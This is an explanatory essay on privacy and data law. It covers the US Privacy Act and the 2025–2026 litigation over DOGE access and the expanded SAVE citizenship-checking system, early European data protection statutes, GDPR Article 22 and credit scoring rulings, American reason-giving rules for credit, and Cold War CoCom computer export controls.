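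Europe also adopted procedural principles, and they did not crowd out stricter rules there. Article 6 of Convention 108 forbids automatic processing of data on race, political opinions, religion, health, sexual life or criminal convictions unless national law provides appropriate safeguards. This is weaker than Miller's ban, since a state can permit the processing. But it singles out some data as especially dangerous, and the OECD experts had thought that probably no such list could be acceptable to everyone. If Europe combined similar procedures with tougher limits, something else must explain much of the American result. Candidates in Ozer's own account include the law-and-order politics of the period and the war on drugs.

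California's amendment has not proved a secure alternative. It is still in the state constitution, but the California Supreme Court narrowed its protection in *Hill v. NCAA*, a 1994 case about drug testing. The court made plaintiffs prove several elements before a claim could proceed and stopped requiring a compelling interest in every case. Ozer blames a conservative majority that formed after voters removed three justices in 1986. The committee had warned in 1973 that courts were poorly suited to deciding what an undefined right covers. Both explanations may be correct, since the effect of a broadly worded right depends heavily on who sits on the court.

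Miller's original point still stands, though. The committee admitted that its principles gave no basis for deciding in advance which data organisations should record. A company could announce what files it kept, show people their records, correct errors and guard the data well, and still collect far more than it needed. Nobody can know whether Congress would have passed a limit on collection in 1974, but the vote in California suggests such a limit would have had public support.

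## Did the US Privacy Act prevent a national data bank?

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, several years after the best-known plan for a national data bank had failed. In 1965 a Social Science Research Council committee of economists, led by Richard Ruggles of Yale, urged the federal government to bring its scattered statistical files together, and the Bureau of the Budget took up the idea as a National Data Center. The center would have held records from agencies such as the Census Bureau, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Social Security Administration (SSA).

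Researchers needed a common identifier to link records about the same person across agencies, for example to see how schooling affected later earnings. The economist Carl Kaysen told a Senate subcommittee in 1967 that the centre would have to identify people somehow, probably by Social Security number, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). But the same number would let an official collect everything the government knew about one person. The proposal drew an immediate public outcry, and after critical hearings in Congress it was "probably dead".

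The Privacy Act therefore did not defeat the National Data Center. The Act's supporters wanted to prevent any similar center in the future, and some hoped to make an Orwellian dossier on a citizen "legally impossible".

### What the Act requires

The Act applies to any system of records, meaning a group of federal records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or identifier. It doesn't cover a drawer of complaint letters filed by date, even if every letter has a name on it. An agency that creates or changes a system of records must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In the notice, the agency must state whose records the system holds, what they contain, who may use them and how people can contest their own records. Before using the information in a new way, the agency must allow at least 30 days for public comment.

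The Act's most important rule bars an agency from disclosing a record to anyone, including another agency, without the written consent of the person the record describes. The rule has exceptions. For example, an agency's own staff may see records they need for their duties, and law enforcement bodies may obtain records by written request.

The most important exception here is for a "routine use". It lets an agency disclose a record if it has announced the use in a notice and the use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the record. Agencies write their own notices, so the compatibility test is the main limit on these disclosures. Courts have looked for a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the purpose of the disclosure and the purpose of the collection. The White House budget office issued looser guidance in 1987, under which a routine use could be anything the executive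 branch considered necessary and proper.

The Act's remedies are narrower than the duties it places on agencies. People can sue to see or correct their own files, and they can claim damages for wilful violations. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court decided that these damages cover only proven financial loss. The 1973 advisory committee had warned that victims could rarely show such loss. An official who wilfully keeps a system of records without publishing a notice commits a misdemeanour and can be fined up to $5,000, but the executive branch decides whether to prosecute its own officials. The Act does not expressly let a court order an agency to stop an unlawful disclosure. People who want such an order sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on challenging federal agencies, but the government disputes that the APA allows this.

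### The 1988 law on computer matching

In the late 1970s, agencies began to compare whole files by computer, for instance to find federal employees who were also drawing welfare. They defended this as a "routine use" under the Privacy Act. Congress responded with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which requires a written agreement before a federal agency discloses records for a matching programme and restricts what the recipient may do with them.

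Congress added that nothing in the 1988 law authorises direct links between agencies' computerised systems, any matching that lacks authority elsewhere in law, or a national data bank that "combines, merges, or links" records held by different agencies. This clause is weaker than a ban, because an agency may still find permission for a data bank in another statute.

For decades Congress usually gave such permission expressly and for a limited purpose. In 1976, for example, a federal commission on privacy found that the IRS was still giving out taxpayers' Social Security numbers, although the Privacy Act appeared to constrain this. Congress then amended the tax code to allow these disclosures in certain circumstances. Twenty years later Congress authorised the SSA to match names and numbers for employers checking workers' immigration status, and specified what the SSA could tell them. Congress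 would have had little need to pass these laws if agencies had felt free to share whatever they liked.

### DOGE and the Social Security files

The Act faced a harder test in 2025. President Donald Trump had created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut spending and overhaul federal computer systems, and its staff sought access to the SSA's records. Two unions and a retirees' group sued. The main dispute was whether the DOGE team at the SSA needed the records for its duties.

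Ellen Hollander, a federal judge in Maryland, thought the plaintiffs were likely to win under both the Privacy Act and the APA. She called the project a "fishing expedition" for fraud and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a court decides the case. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, voted nine to six against suspending it, as The Jackpot's *DOGE Wins at Supreme Court; Conservative Majority Ends Limits on Data Access* reported. The injunction was fairly narrow. The plaintiffs stressed that it blocked access only for team members who had not yet had training and background checks.

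In June 2025 the Supreme Court nevertheless granted a stay, which suspends a lower court's order during an appeal. The Supreme Court's unsigned order was three paragraphs long, according to The Jackpot's *Supreme Court Sides With Trump in Two DOGE Suits*. It listed the usual criteria for a stay but did not explain how the Privacy Act applied, so later courts can learn very little from it about what the Act means.

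The stay still mattered in practice, because it gave the team access ten months before the full Fourth Circuit ruled on the appeal, on 10 April 2026. A ruling that late could not undo the disclosure of what people had already read. The plaintiffs had argued that no later remedy could make up for the disclosure, because the invasion of privacy was itself the harm.

### How the citizenship-checking system grew

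A second case raised the question of a national data bank more directly. In 1986 Congress created the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE), now run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), so that agencies could check the immigration status of applicants for certain public benefits. Until 2025 a state official usually had to enter an immigration number, could look up only one person at a time, and could not check most people born in the United States, because DHS had no file on them.

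On 25 March 2025 Trump ordered DHS and the SSA to give state and local election officials a way to check voters' citizenship. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 May and launched the new system a week later. The League of Women Voters (2026), a group that registers voters, quoted in its complaint the agencies' aim of "a single, reliable source" for such checks nationwide.

An election office can now upload a spreadsheet with the name, birth date and full or partial Social Security number of every voter on its roll. SAVE sends these details to the SSA, which compares them with its master file. The SSA tells DHS which details match, whether its records show the person as a citizen, and whether the person has died. If the office supplied only the last four digits of a number, the SSA gives DHS the other five. When the records do not confirm citizenship and an immigration number is available,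 SAVE searches other federal systems, and a DHS analyst may then review the case. The election office receives either a confirmation or an instruction to get more information, which may mean asking the voter for proof. DHS keeps a record of each check for ten years.

Use of the system rose from about 25 million queries in the 2024 fiscal year to 200 million in 2025, according to the dissent in the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Between January 2025 and April 2026, 27 states ran about 60 million checks on voters.

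Many naturalised citizens got their Social Security numbers while they were still foreigners, and they don't have to tell the SSA about their change of citizenship until they need a new card or claim a benefit. The SSA considers its citizenship data accurate for its own programmes but possibly out of date for other uses. Where the records misclassified citizens, Texas officials made some prove their status and cancelled the registrations of others. The National Driver Register had caused similar trouble in the early 1970s.

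### The ruling of 22 June 2026

The League, several of its state branches and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, sued in September 2025. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused emergency relief in November because the plaintiffs had not yet shown irreparable harm. By June 2026 states had run their voter rolls through the system, and she ruled for the plaintiffs and set aside both the expanded system and the two notices that described it.

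The judge found two kinds of Privacy Act violation. The first was the disclosure itself. The SSA had collected the information to run its benefits and establish who was authorised to work, and she saw no connection between those purposes and states' checks on voters. The agencies therefore could not make the sharing a "routine use" simply by announcing it. The government argued that the SSA had never "collected" Social Security numbers because it issues them. The judge answered that the SSA collects a record when it attaches the number to the name and other details on a person's application. She also rejected the budget office's looser 1987 test, because the statute requires a compatible purpose and the executive cannot substitute its own view of what is necessary. Texas, which had joined the case to defend the system, invoked the law enforcement exception, but no agency had made the written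 request that the exception requires.

The other violation was procedural. DHS ran the expanded SAVE system for five months without publishing a notice about it, although it had published at least eight notices about SAVE between 2001 and 2020. In internal reviews in July and September 2025, DHS recorded that the change was "not in compliance" with the Act. DHS and the SSA published notices only after a hearing in the lawsuit. The DHS notice took effect immediately, before anyone could comment, and its new routine uses were to start on the last day for comments.

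The government's more basic objection was that the APA does not allow a suit where another adequate remedy exists. Sauer, the government's chief advocate at the Supreme Court, later made this argument there in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*. He argued that the Privacy Act carefully limits when a court may control an agency's future conduct, and that plaintiffs cannot escape those limits by suing under a different law. The judge thought the APA's rule was meant to prevent duplicate lawsuits. She saw no duplication here because the Privacy Act provides no way to stop an unlawful disclosure or to enforce the comment period. She also relied on *Doe v. Stephens*, a 1988 D.C. Circuit decision that had allowed such a suit.

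This dispute matters a great deal for the Act's future because it is about whether a court can shut down a programme that shares records illegally, as the judge says it can. If the government is right, an agency running such a programme risks little beyond claims for damages from people who can prove a financial loss.

The judge also relied on grounds outside the Privacy Act, finding that the system broke a confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act and that the agencies had acted arbitrarily. She did not rule on the plaintiffs' claims under the 1988 matching law, so that law's clause about a national data bank served only as evidence of what Congress had feared.

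### Two appeals, two other statutes

After the ruling, DHS switched off the new features. But it had already promised the same features to Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio to settle a lawsuit they had brought, and on 7 July a federal court in Florida ordered it to keep the promise. DHS then restored the features for those four states only.

On 4 September the D.C. Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to suspend Judge Sooknanan's order. The majority relied entirely on the Social Security Act and expressly left the Privacy Act aside. The Social Security Act makes Social Security numbers and related records confidential if officials obtain or maintain them under a law passed since 1 October 1990. The government had raised its main arguments about this rule only after losing the case, and the majority declined to excuse the delay. It also found the arguments unconvincing as they stood, noting,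 for example, that when the SSA completes a partial number for DHS, it reveals digits that DHS did not have. Judge Gregory Katsas dissented. He thought the rule did not cover the data the SSA gave DHS, because the SSA collects it under laws passed in 1935 and 1972.

On 25 September the Supreme Court let the system resume in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The majority agreed that the plaintiffs probably had the right to sue, because at least one League member, a naturalised citizen in Louisiana with outdated SSA records, would probably have had to produce extra proof of citizenship. But it thought their claims would probably fail because of a section of a 1996 immigration law, 8 U.S.C. 1373.

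Under that section, no government body or official may restrict another from sending DHS information about a person's citizenship or immigration status, regardless of any other law. DHS must also answer state and local inquiries about status. The majority reasoned that otherwise an official who held such information would break the Privacy Act by sharing it and the 1996 law by withholding it. It concluded that Congress was unlikely to have intended this and that the 1996 law therefore probably prevails.

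Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, argued that the section forbids restrictions imposed by bodies and officials, and that a statute's ban on disclosure is not such a restriction. The majority called this distinction illusory because officials are the people who invoke the statute.

Both readings have problems. Jackson's gives less effect to the words "notwithstanding any other provision of Federal law". The majority's gives sweeping effect to a section that Congress passed largely to stop cities from forbidding their employees to talk to immigration officials. The D.C. Circuit had pointed out that the same 1996 law expressly authorised limited matching of Social Security numbers for employers, which suggests that Congress would have expressly authorised other matching if it had wanted to allow it. The section also concerns information on citizenship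 and immigration status, but the new system transfers Social Security numbers, birth dates and death records as well.

The justices also disagreed about harm. The majority thought the lower court's order hurt the government by denying it the programme it considered best for the job. According to Roll Call's *Supreme Court revives expansion of federal voter database* (2026), the majority added that federal law already bars mass changes to voter rolls shortly before an election, though states could still look up individual voters. Jackson answered that burdening even a few lawful voters was worse than stopping the government from doing something it probably had no power to do. Stella's *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database* quotes passages in which Jackson accused the majority of weighing only one side.

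A stay reflects a prediction about an appeal and does not finally decide the case. This one lasts until the D.C. Circuit rules and the Supreme Court has dealt with any further appeal. Its docket listed nothing new by 29 November 2026.

### How much did the Act prevent?

It is reasonable to argue that the Act still works. It is 52 years old, and it helped plaintiffs shut down most of a large federal programme for three months. DHS's own reviewers recorded that the programme broke the Act, which gave the court some of its best evidence. The Supreme Court's reasoning also leaves much of the Act intact. The justices did not adopt the government's broad view of routine uses or its argument that plaintiffs could not use the APA. An agency that wanted to pool medical and tax records would need some authority other than a law about citizenship.

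But the Privacy Act was only partly responsible for the three months. The Social Security Act provided a separate ground for the June ruling, and it was the only ground the appeals court used when it kept the order in force. Social Security's confidentiality rules began with a 1937 regulation and don't depend on the Privacy Act, so a judge could have reached the same result without it.

Timing also favours the agencies. DHS launched the expanded system without notice in May 2025, and thirteen months passed before a court stopped it. By then the SSA had disclosed the records and Texas had cancelled registrations. The DOGE team also got access well before the appeal was over. The notice requirement is supposed to let the public object before a new use begins, but an agency that ignores it can publish a notice later and argue that the defect no longer matters. Judge Sooknanan rejected that argument,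 but the system is running despite the ruling.

Whether the new SAVE is a national data bank depends on how the term is defined. The SSA and DHS keep separate files, and SAVE passes questions and answers between them, so it is not the single collection of tapes that the public feared in 1966. But the 1988 clause also covered systems that only link records, and linked files can reveal as much as merged ones if officials can query them about anyone in seconds. Networks and a common number have removed most of the technical obstacles that made a master file look remote in 1973. The Act still works fairly well despite this change because it regulates the passing of records between agencies, wherever they are stored.

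It is hard to say whether the United States would have had a central data bank decades ago without the Act. Public hostility had already defeated one plan, and many agencies had their own confidentiality laws. Sweden, another early adopter of a privacy statute, has long had a national population register and a personal number that public bodies share. A privacy law can therefore coexist with central records where the public accepts them, and American distrust of such records may have done more than the Act to keep federal files separate. The Act mostly made consolidation slower and easier to challenge, and Congress could always pass another law to permit more of it.

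## Which rules in the first data protection laws survived?

Only one of Europe's five best-known early data protection statutes, the French law of 1978, is still in force, and it has been heavily amended. Hesse, Sweden, West Germany and Britain all passed replacements between 1978 and 1998. But many rules from the repealed statutes are still law, because the EU adopted similar ones in a 1995 directive and again in the GDPR.

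The five legislatures broadly agreed on the fair information practices but disagreed about how to make record-keepers follow them.

| Statute | Whom it covered | Step before starting a file | Supervisor | Data sent abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse, 1970 | Public bodies in the state | None | Commissioner elected by the state parliament | No rule |
| Sweden, 1973 | Public bodies and firms | Permit | Data Inspection Board | Permit |
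| West Germany, 1977 | Federal bodies and firms | None for most | Federal commissioner, state authorities, officers inside firms | No general limit |
| France, 1978 | Public bodies and firms | Commission's opinion for public bodies, declaration for firms | National commission (CNIL) | Government could require authorisation |
| Britain, 1984 | Public bodies and firms | Registration | Data Protection Registrar | Registrar could forbid a transfer |

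Hesse's commissioner could inspect, advise and report, but could not give orders. He also had to monitor whether computers were shifting power from elected assemblies to the executive, since the officials who ran them would have the best information. The GDPR does not give data protection authorities this second task.

West Germany's 1977 data protection law forbade processing personal data unless a law allowed it or the person consented. The GDPR has the same structure, with a longer list of permitted grounds. The German law also required any firm with at least five employees permanently engaged in automated processing to appoint a data protection officer. The GDPR requires such officers in public bodies and in firms whose main business involves sensitive data or monitoring people on a large scale.

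### Permits and registers

Sweden's system was the strictest. In 1995 the Swedish government said the Data Act was meant to protect people from undue intrusion through computerised records. The Data Inspection Board decided on permit applications and supervised the files it had approved. It could attach conditions to a permit, such as rules on what a file might contain. Files that the government or parliament ordered needed no permit, but the Board had to give an opinion on them first.

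Individual permits were workable while computers were few and expensive. But *The Data Act 1973* (1973) defined a personal file as any "file, list or other notes" about identifiable people that someone kept by automatic data processing. Once ordinary offices had computers, the definition covered a chess club's membership list as well as a tax register. In 1982 parliament replaced individual permits for most files with a simple licence for whoever kept them, and the Board examined only the more sensitive files in advance. The Swedish government's bill of December 1997, *Personuppgiftslag* (1997), replaced the whole Act and implemented the EU directive. An inquiry for the Swedish government (2002) titled its account of the change "from permits to supervision".

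Britain chose registration, which was less demanding but applied to almost anyone who held personal data on a computer. Holders had to tell the Registrar what the data were, where they came from, what they were for, who might receive them and which countries they might go to. Holding data without registering was a crime. By the mid-2010s the register had more than 400,000 entries, which recorded only what organisations said they did with data. Spending ten minutes on each entry would have taken one official about 40 years of full-time work.

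The 1995 directive made notification to an authority the general rule across the EU, but allowed exemptions. When the European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, it estimated that notification cost businesses €130 million a year. The GDPR ended the duty because, according to Recital 89 in its introductory explanation, notification was a burden and "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data".

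Under the GDPR, organisations now keep their own records of what they do with data and show them to the authority on request. They must assess the risks in writing before any high-risk processing. If they cannot reduce a high risk, they must consult the authority before starting. This duty to consult is the GDPR's closest equivalent to a Swedish permit, though it applies to far fewer systems.

Organisations in Britain have not had to describe their data processing to the regulator since 2018, but most still pay it an annual fee, and it publishes a register of those that have paid. The fee covers much of the regulator's budget, so the government had a reason to keep it whether or not registration protected anyone.

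Permits may have done some good while they lasted, because organisations had to explain a file before spending money on it, when changes were still cheap. But both schemes required the authority to do work for every new file, and the number of files grew far faster than any authority's staff.

### Authorities, rights and transfers abroad

The independent authority is the most successful invention of the early statutes. Every EU country has at least one, as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires. In 2010 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that Germany had broken EU law by letting state governments oversee the authorities that supervised private firms. Today's authorities are much stronger than Hesse's first commissioner, since they can order a firm to stop processing data and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

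Data protection authorities may also explain why other rules lasted. Each has a staff and a budget, publishes reports, and advises legislators who want to change the law. This would be an example of policy feedback, in which a policy creates institutions that later protect it. The United States did not create a comparable body when it passed the Privacy Act in 1974, and individuals have had to bring most of the cases themselves. But European voters and courts may have cared more about data protection, in which case the authorities are partly a result of that support.

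The rights to see and correct one's own data also survived, and the GDPR adds more, including a right to take data to a competitor. These rights have the advantage of requiring no work from an authority until somebody complains.

Limits on sending data abroad began as a way to stop firms from avoiding the law. Sweden required the Board's permission before anyone sent personal data to another country for computer processing. In 1989, France's CNIL allowed Fiat's French subsidiary to send employee records to its parent in Italy, which had no data protection law, after the companies signed a contract that promised French standards of protection. Firms now use standard contracts of this kind for transfers out of the EU when the European Commission has not recognised the destination's law as adequate.

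The limits on sending data abroad still have a large effect, though they have done more to make foreign governments offer assurances than to keep data in Europe. In May 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion over transfers of Facebook users' data to the United States, but transfers have mostly continued. The EU's Court of Justice struck down EU–US transfer arrangements in 2015 and 2020, and negotiators replaced each one. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the third arrangement in September 2025.

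### From a French rule of 1978 to Article 22

Article 2 of the French law limited the use of automated personality profiles in decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour. Courts could not base these decisions on such a profile. Government bodies and private firms could use one, but not as the only basis for their decision. Article 3 let people learn and dispute the reasoning behind automated processing when an organisation used the results against them.

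The 1995 directive extended a version of this rule to all member states. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. It dropped the stricter rule for courts, which France kept in its own law. It also let states allow such decisions under a contract or a statute, with safeguards.

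Article 22 of the GDPR keeps the core of the directive's rule. It covers decisions about a person that are made by automated processing alone and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The article also restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

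For decades the rule had little effect. The word "solely" let an employer or bank avoid it by having a member of staff approve the computer's result. Lawyers had long worried about this wording, according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. People who never learned that a computer had rejected them could not complain, and before the GDPR most authorities could impose only small fines.

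Many decisions also involved two companies. A credit bureau calculated a score and a bank used it, so the bureau could say that it made no decision and the bank could say that its staff made it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning in 2014, when it said that a score counted as an automated decision only if the lender acted on it without further review of its own. The court also let the credit bureau SCHUFA keep its formula secret.

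### What the EU's highest court decided about credit scores

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, 45 years after the French law, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted. The case again concerned SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to let her see her data and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

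She complained to the Hesse data protection commissioner, whose office the 1970 statute created. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. She sued, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court found that all three conditions were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The effect was significant because the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost every case where the score was too low.

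The judges were concerned that, under a narrower reading, only the bank would count as making a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its method, and the bank could not explain a method it did not know. They also held that Article 22 is a "prohibition in principle", although it is worded as a right. An organisation therefore breaks it by making a forbidden decision, even if the person affected never objects.

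SCHUFA could still rely on an exception, such as a German law that authorised scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany had such a law, because the relevant provision covered using scores but not calculating them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but required any such law to protect the people scored and respect the GDPR's general principles.

Under the ruling, whether a bureau breaks the law now depends partly on how its customers use its scores, which it may not know and cannot fully control. If a bank treats the score as one of several factors, the same score could fall outside Article 22. That might make the bank's decisions fairer, or it might change only the bank's written procedures. Authorities would have to compare scores with outcomes to find out which.

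In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract of €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The judges held that she was entitled to a clear account of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claims a trade secret, it must give the material to the authority or court, which decides what she may see.

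SCHUFA's score came from statistical comparison with groups of similar people, but the court's test would apply to a score from any type of software, including a neural network. Suppose a recruitment company uses a language model to rate job applicants from 0 to 100, and an employer rejects almost everyone below 60. By the court's reasoning, the recruitment company is probably making an automated decision about each of them, even if someone at the employer signs the rejection letters.

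National courts have also examined whether human review was more than nominal. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over suspected fraud, because Uber had not shown that its staff did more than a token check. France's Constitutional Council went further in 2018, ruling that public bodies may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control.

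Article 22 covers only decisions about particular people, so it does not apply to an AI system that causes harm in some other way, for example by giving many users bad medical advice. It also allows a reviewer who has real authority to accept nearly all of the system's decisions.

### The American duty to give reasons

American credit law instead lets lenders automate decisions as much as they like but requires them to tell people about the result.

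The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers reports from credit bureaus and similar agencies. A firm that refuses someone credit, insurance or a job even partly because of such a report must tell the person and name the agency. The person can then see the file and dispute errors. Since July 2011, lenders have also had to disclose any credit score they used in a refusal and the main factors that lowered it.

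The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex or marital status in lending. In 1976 Congress extended it to race, age and other characteristics, and gave rejected applicants a right to a statement of specific reasons. Lenders generally have 30 days to notify an applicant of their decision. Under the Act's implementing regulation, it is not enough to say that the applicant's score was too low or that the applicant failed to meet internal standards.

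Official guidance on the regulation describes how to find the reasons in a points-based system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 120:

| Factor | Applicant | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 35 | 10 |
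| Use of available credit | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| Total | 95 | 122 | 27 |

The lender would list payment history first and time in the current job second. It does not have to explain why a short time in a job lowers the score.

The calculation is simple because each factor adds its points separately. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. For example, a new job may matter only for applicants with high debts. There is then no single correct way to divide the shortfall among the factors, so lenders use approximations, and two reasonable methods can produce different lists of reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, warned in 2022 that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons however complex their models are. A lender that cannot do so with a particular model is not allowed to use it for these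 decisions.

The American rule has probably affected more decisions than Article 22 and its predecessors. It applies whether a person, a computer or both made the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by involving a person. It also changed credit scores themselves, which in America come with standard codes for the main reasons behind them. SCHUFA's reply to OQ suggests that not all bureaus would have provided these reasons voluntarily. German law did not require a comparable list, and SCHUFA withheld the factors behind her score. One bureau's conduct is weak evidence, but this kind of comparison can show what difference a rule made.

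Once Americans have the reasons, though, they get less help. They can correct a false entry in their file, but neither Act lets them demand that a human reconsider a decision based on an accurate one. Many automated decisions also fall outside both Acts, such as an employer's ranking of applicants from their application forms. In January 2026, job applicants in California sued Eightfold, which sells AI recruitment software, arguing that its ratings of candidates are consumer reports under the 1970 Act.

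The EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, is closer to the American rule. If a lender's assessment of an applicant involves automated processing, the applicant can ask for an explanation and for a human to review the decision. The assessment does not have to be solely automated, so a lender cannot avoid these duties by involving a member of staff.

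### Proposed and recent changes

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on technology. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the change would abandon a prohibition that has only limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, member states' governments were also reluctant, and their first draft in the Council of the EU left the change out.

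The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on the governments' second draft, brought back a narrower change. It kept the prohibition but clarified, in the exception for contracts, that an automated decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it. A further draft by the Council of the EU (2026) in May did the same.

This clarification could matter more than the rewording. A bank can always employ people to read loan applications, so on a strict reading automation is hardly ever necessary. If the option of using people no longer rules out the exception, the exception could cover most routine lending and leave Article 22 a prohibition mainly in name. Customers could still ask for human intervention and contest the result. Supporters of the change can reply that these rights protect customers better than a ban that firms evaded for decades.

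The drafts would also trim other early rules. Organisations would no longer have to send the authority their data protection officer's contact details, one of the few routine filings left. They could refuse a request for access to data if they showed that the person meant to abuse the right, for example by provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation.

On 21 October 2026, the governments agreed on a common position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). It would let companies train AI on personal data if they had a legitimate interest in doing so, though people could object. Rudl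 expected the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations on a final text can begin only after that, so Article 22 is unchanged for now.

Britain has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law with rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means on most of the legal grounds for processing data, provided they inform people and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the outcome. The old prohibition, with narrow exceptions, remains only for decisions that use sensitive data. The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if no human had meaningful involvement in it, which should make token approval by staff a weaker defence. In December 2025 the European Commission renewed its finding that British law protects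 data adequately, so British firms have kept their access to European data despite the change.

Both American credit Acts remain in force. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed ending claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act against lending rules that seem neutral but disadvantage a protected group. The proposal would not change the duty to give reasons, so a rejected applicant would still learn which factors had counted against her. But she could no longer use the Act to challenge a factor for unfairly excluding people like her unless the lender had intended it to.

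## What remains of the Cold War controls on computer exports?

CoCom, the Western allies' committee on strategic exports, closed in 1994. Its members kept much of its control list and its practice of defining a sensitive computer by speed, and the United States now takes a similar approach to AI chips. It is hard to say how much the original controls achieved, because Soviet computing had many other problems.

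### How CoCom worked

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes CoCom, which had no treaty behind it, as an informal agreement. This informality suited governments that preferred to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc. Delegates met in Paris to negotiate common lists of controlled goods, including computers and encryption equipment. Each government then wrote the lists into its own rules and licensed its own exporters. If a firm wanted to sell a listed item for civilian use, its government could ask the other members for an exception, and a single objection blocked the sale.

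Computers joined the list in 1958. Because fast machines had both civilian and military uses, the delegates sorted them by performance instead of purpose. In December 1975 Henry Kissinger told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that American policy ruled out selling China or the Soviet Union a computer that did ten million operations a second. A limit like this is practical for licensing officials because they can check a machine's speed on paper but can only guess what a buyer intends.

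In 1976 a Pentagon advisory group under Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, argued in the Bucy report that export controls should focus less on products and more on the know-how for designing and manufacturing them. A computer is out of date within a few years, but a country that learns to make computers can go on making better ones. The Pentagon responded with a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas.

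This idea is hard to apply because the same know-how serves factories and armies. Bucy's group even thought that ordinary commercial use of computers should be controlled, because it improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its allies to restrict exports of personal computers too. The Pentagon was still defending those limits in the 1980s, when shops all over the world sold the machines.

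### Theft, smuggling and exceptions

The Soviet Union stole much of the technology it could not buy. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to do this, and by the early 1980s about a thousand agents were collecting foreign technology, about sixty of them working from the consulate near Silicon Valley. Smugglers worked through front companies. In November 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of a VAX-11/782, a powerful American minicomputer, that a dealer had shipped through South Africa, bound for the Soviet Union.

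In the most notorious case, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had turned the business down until it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment, an example of how each member's lapses gave the others a reason to stop complying.

Members also loosened the controls legally, through exceptions that ran into the thousands each year during the détente of the 1970s. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) uses archives from several countries to show how this worked for China. In 1969, CoCom made licensing stricter for China than for the Soviet Union on 42 items. By March 1975, members had dropped the difference for every item except computers.

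In 1974 a French oil firm and the French subsidiary of Control Data, an American manufacturer, agreed to sell China a Cyber 172 computer to process seismic data from offshore oil exploration. The sale needed American consent, and Washington had just refused to let another firm, Burroughs, sell China a comparable general-purpose machine. China would not accept the inspections required for the Burroughs machine. The Cyber's narrow purpose made a compromise easier. Control Data offered to keep a technician on site for eighteen months, without unrestricted access to the computer, and the United States withdrew its objection in October 1976. Paperwork delayed delivery until September 1979.

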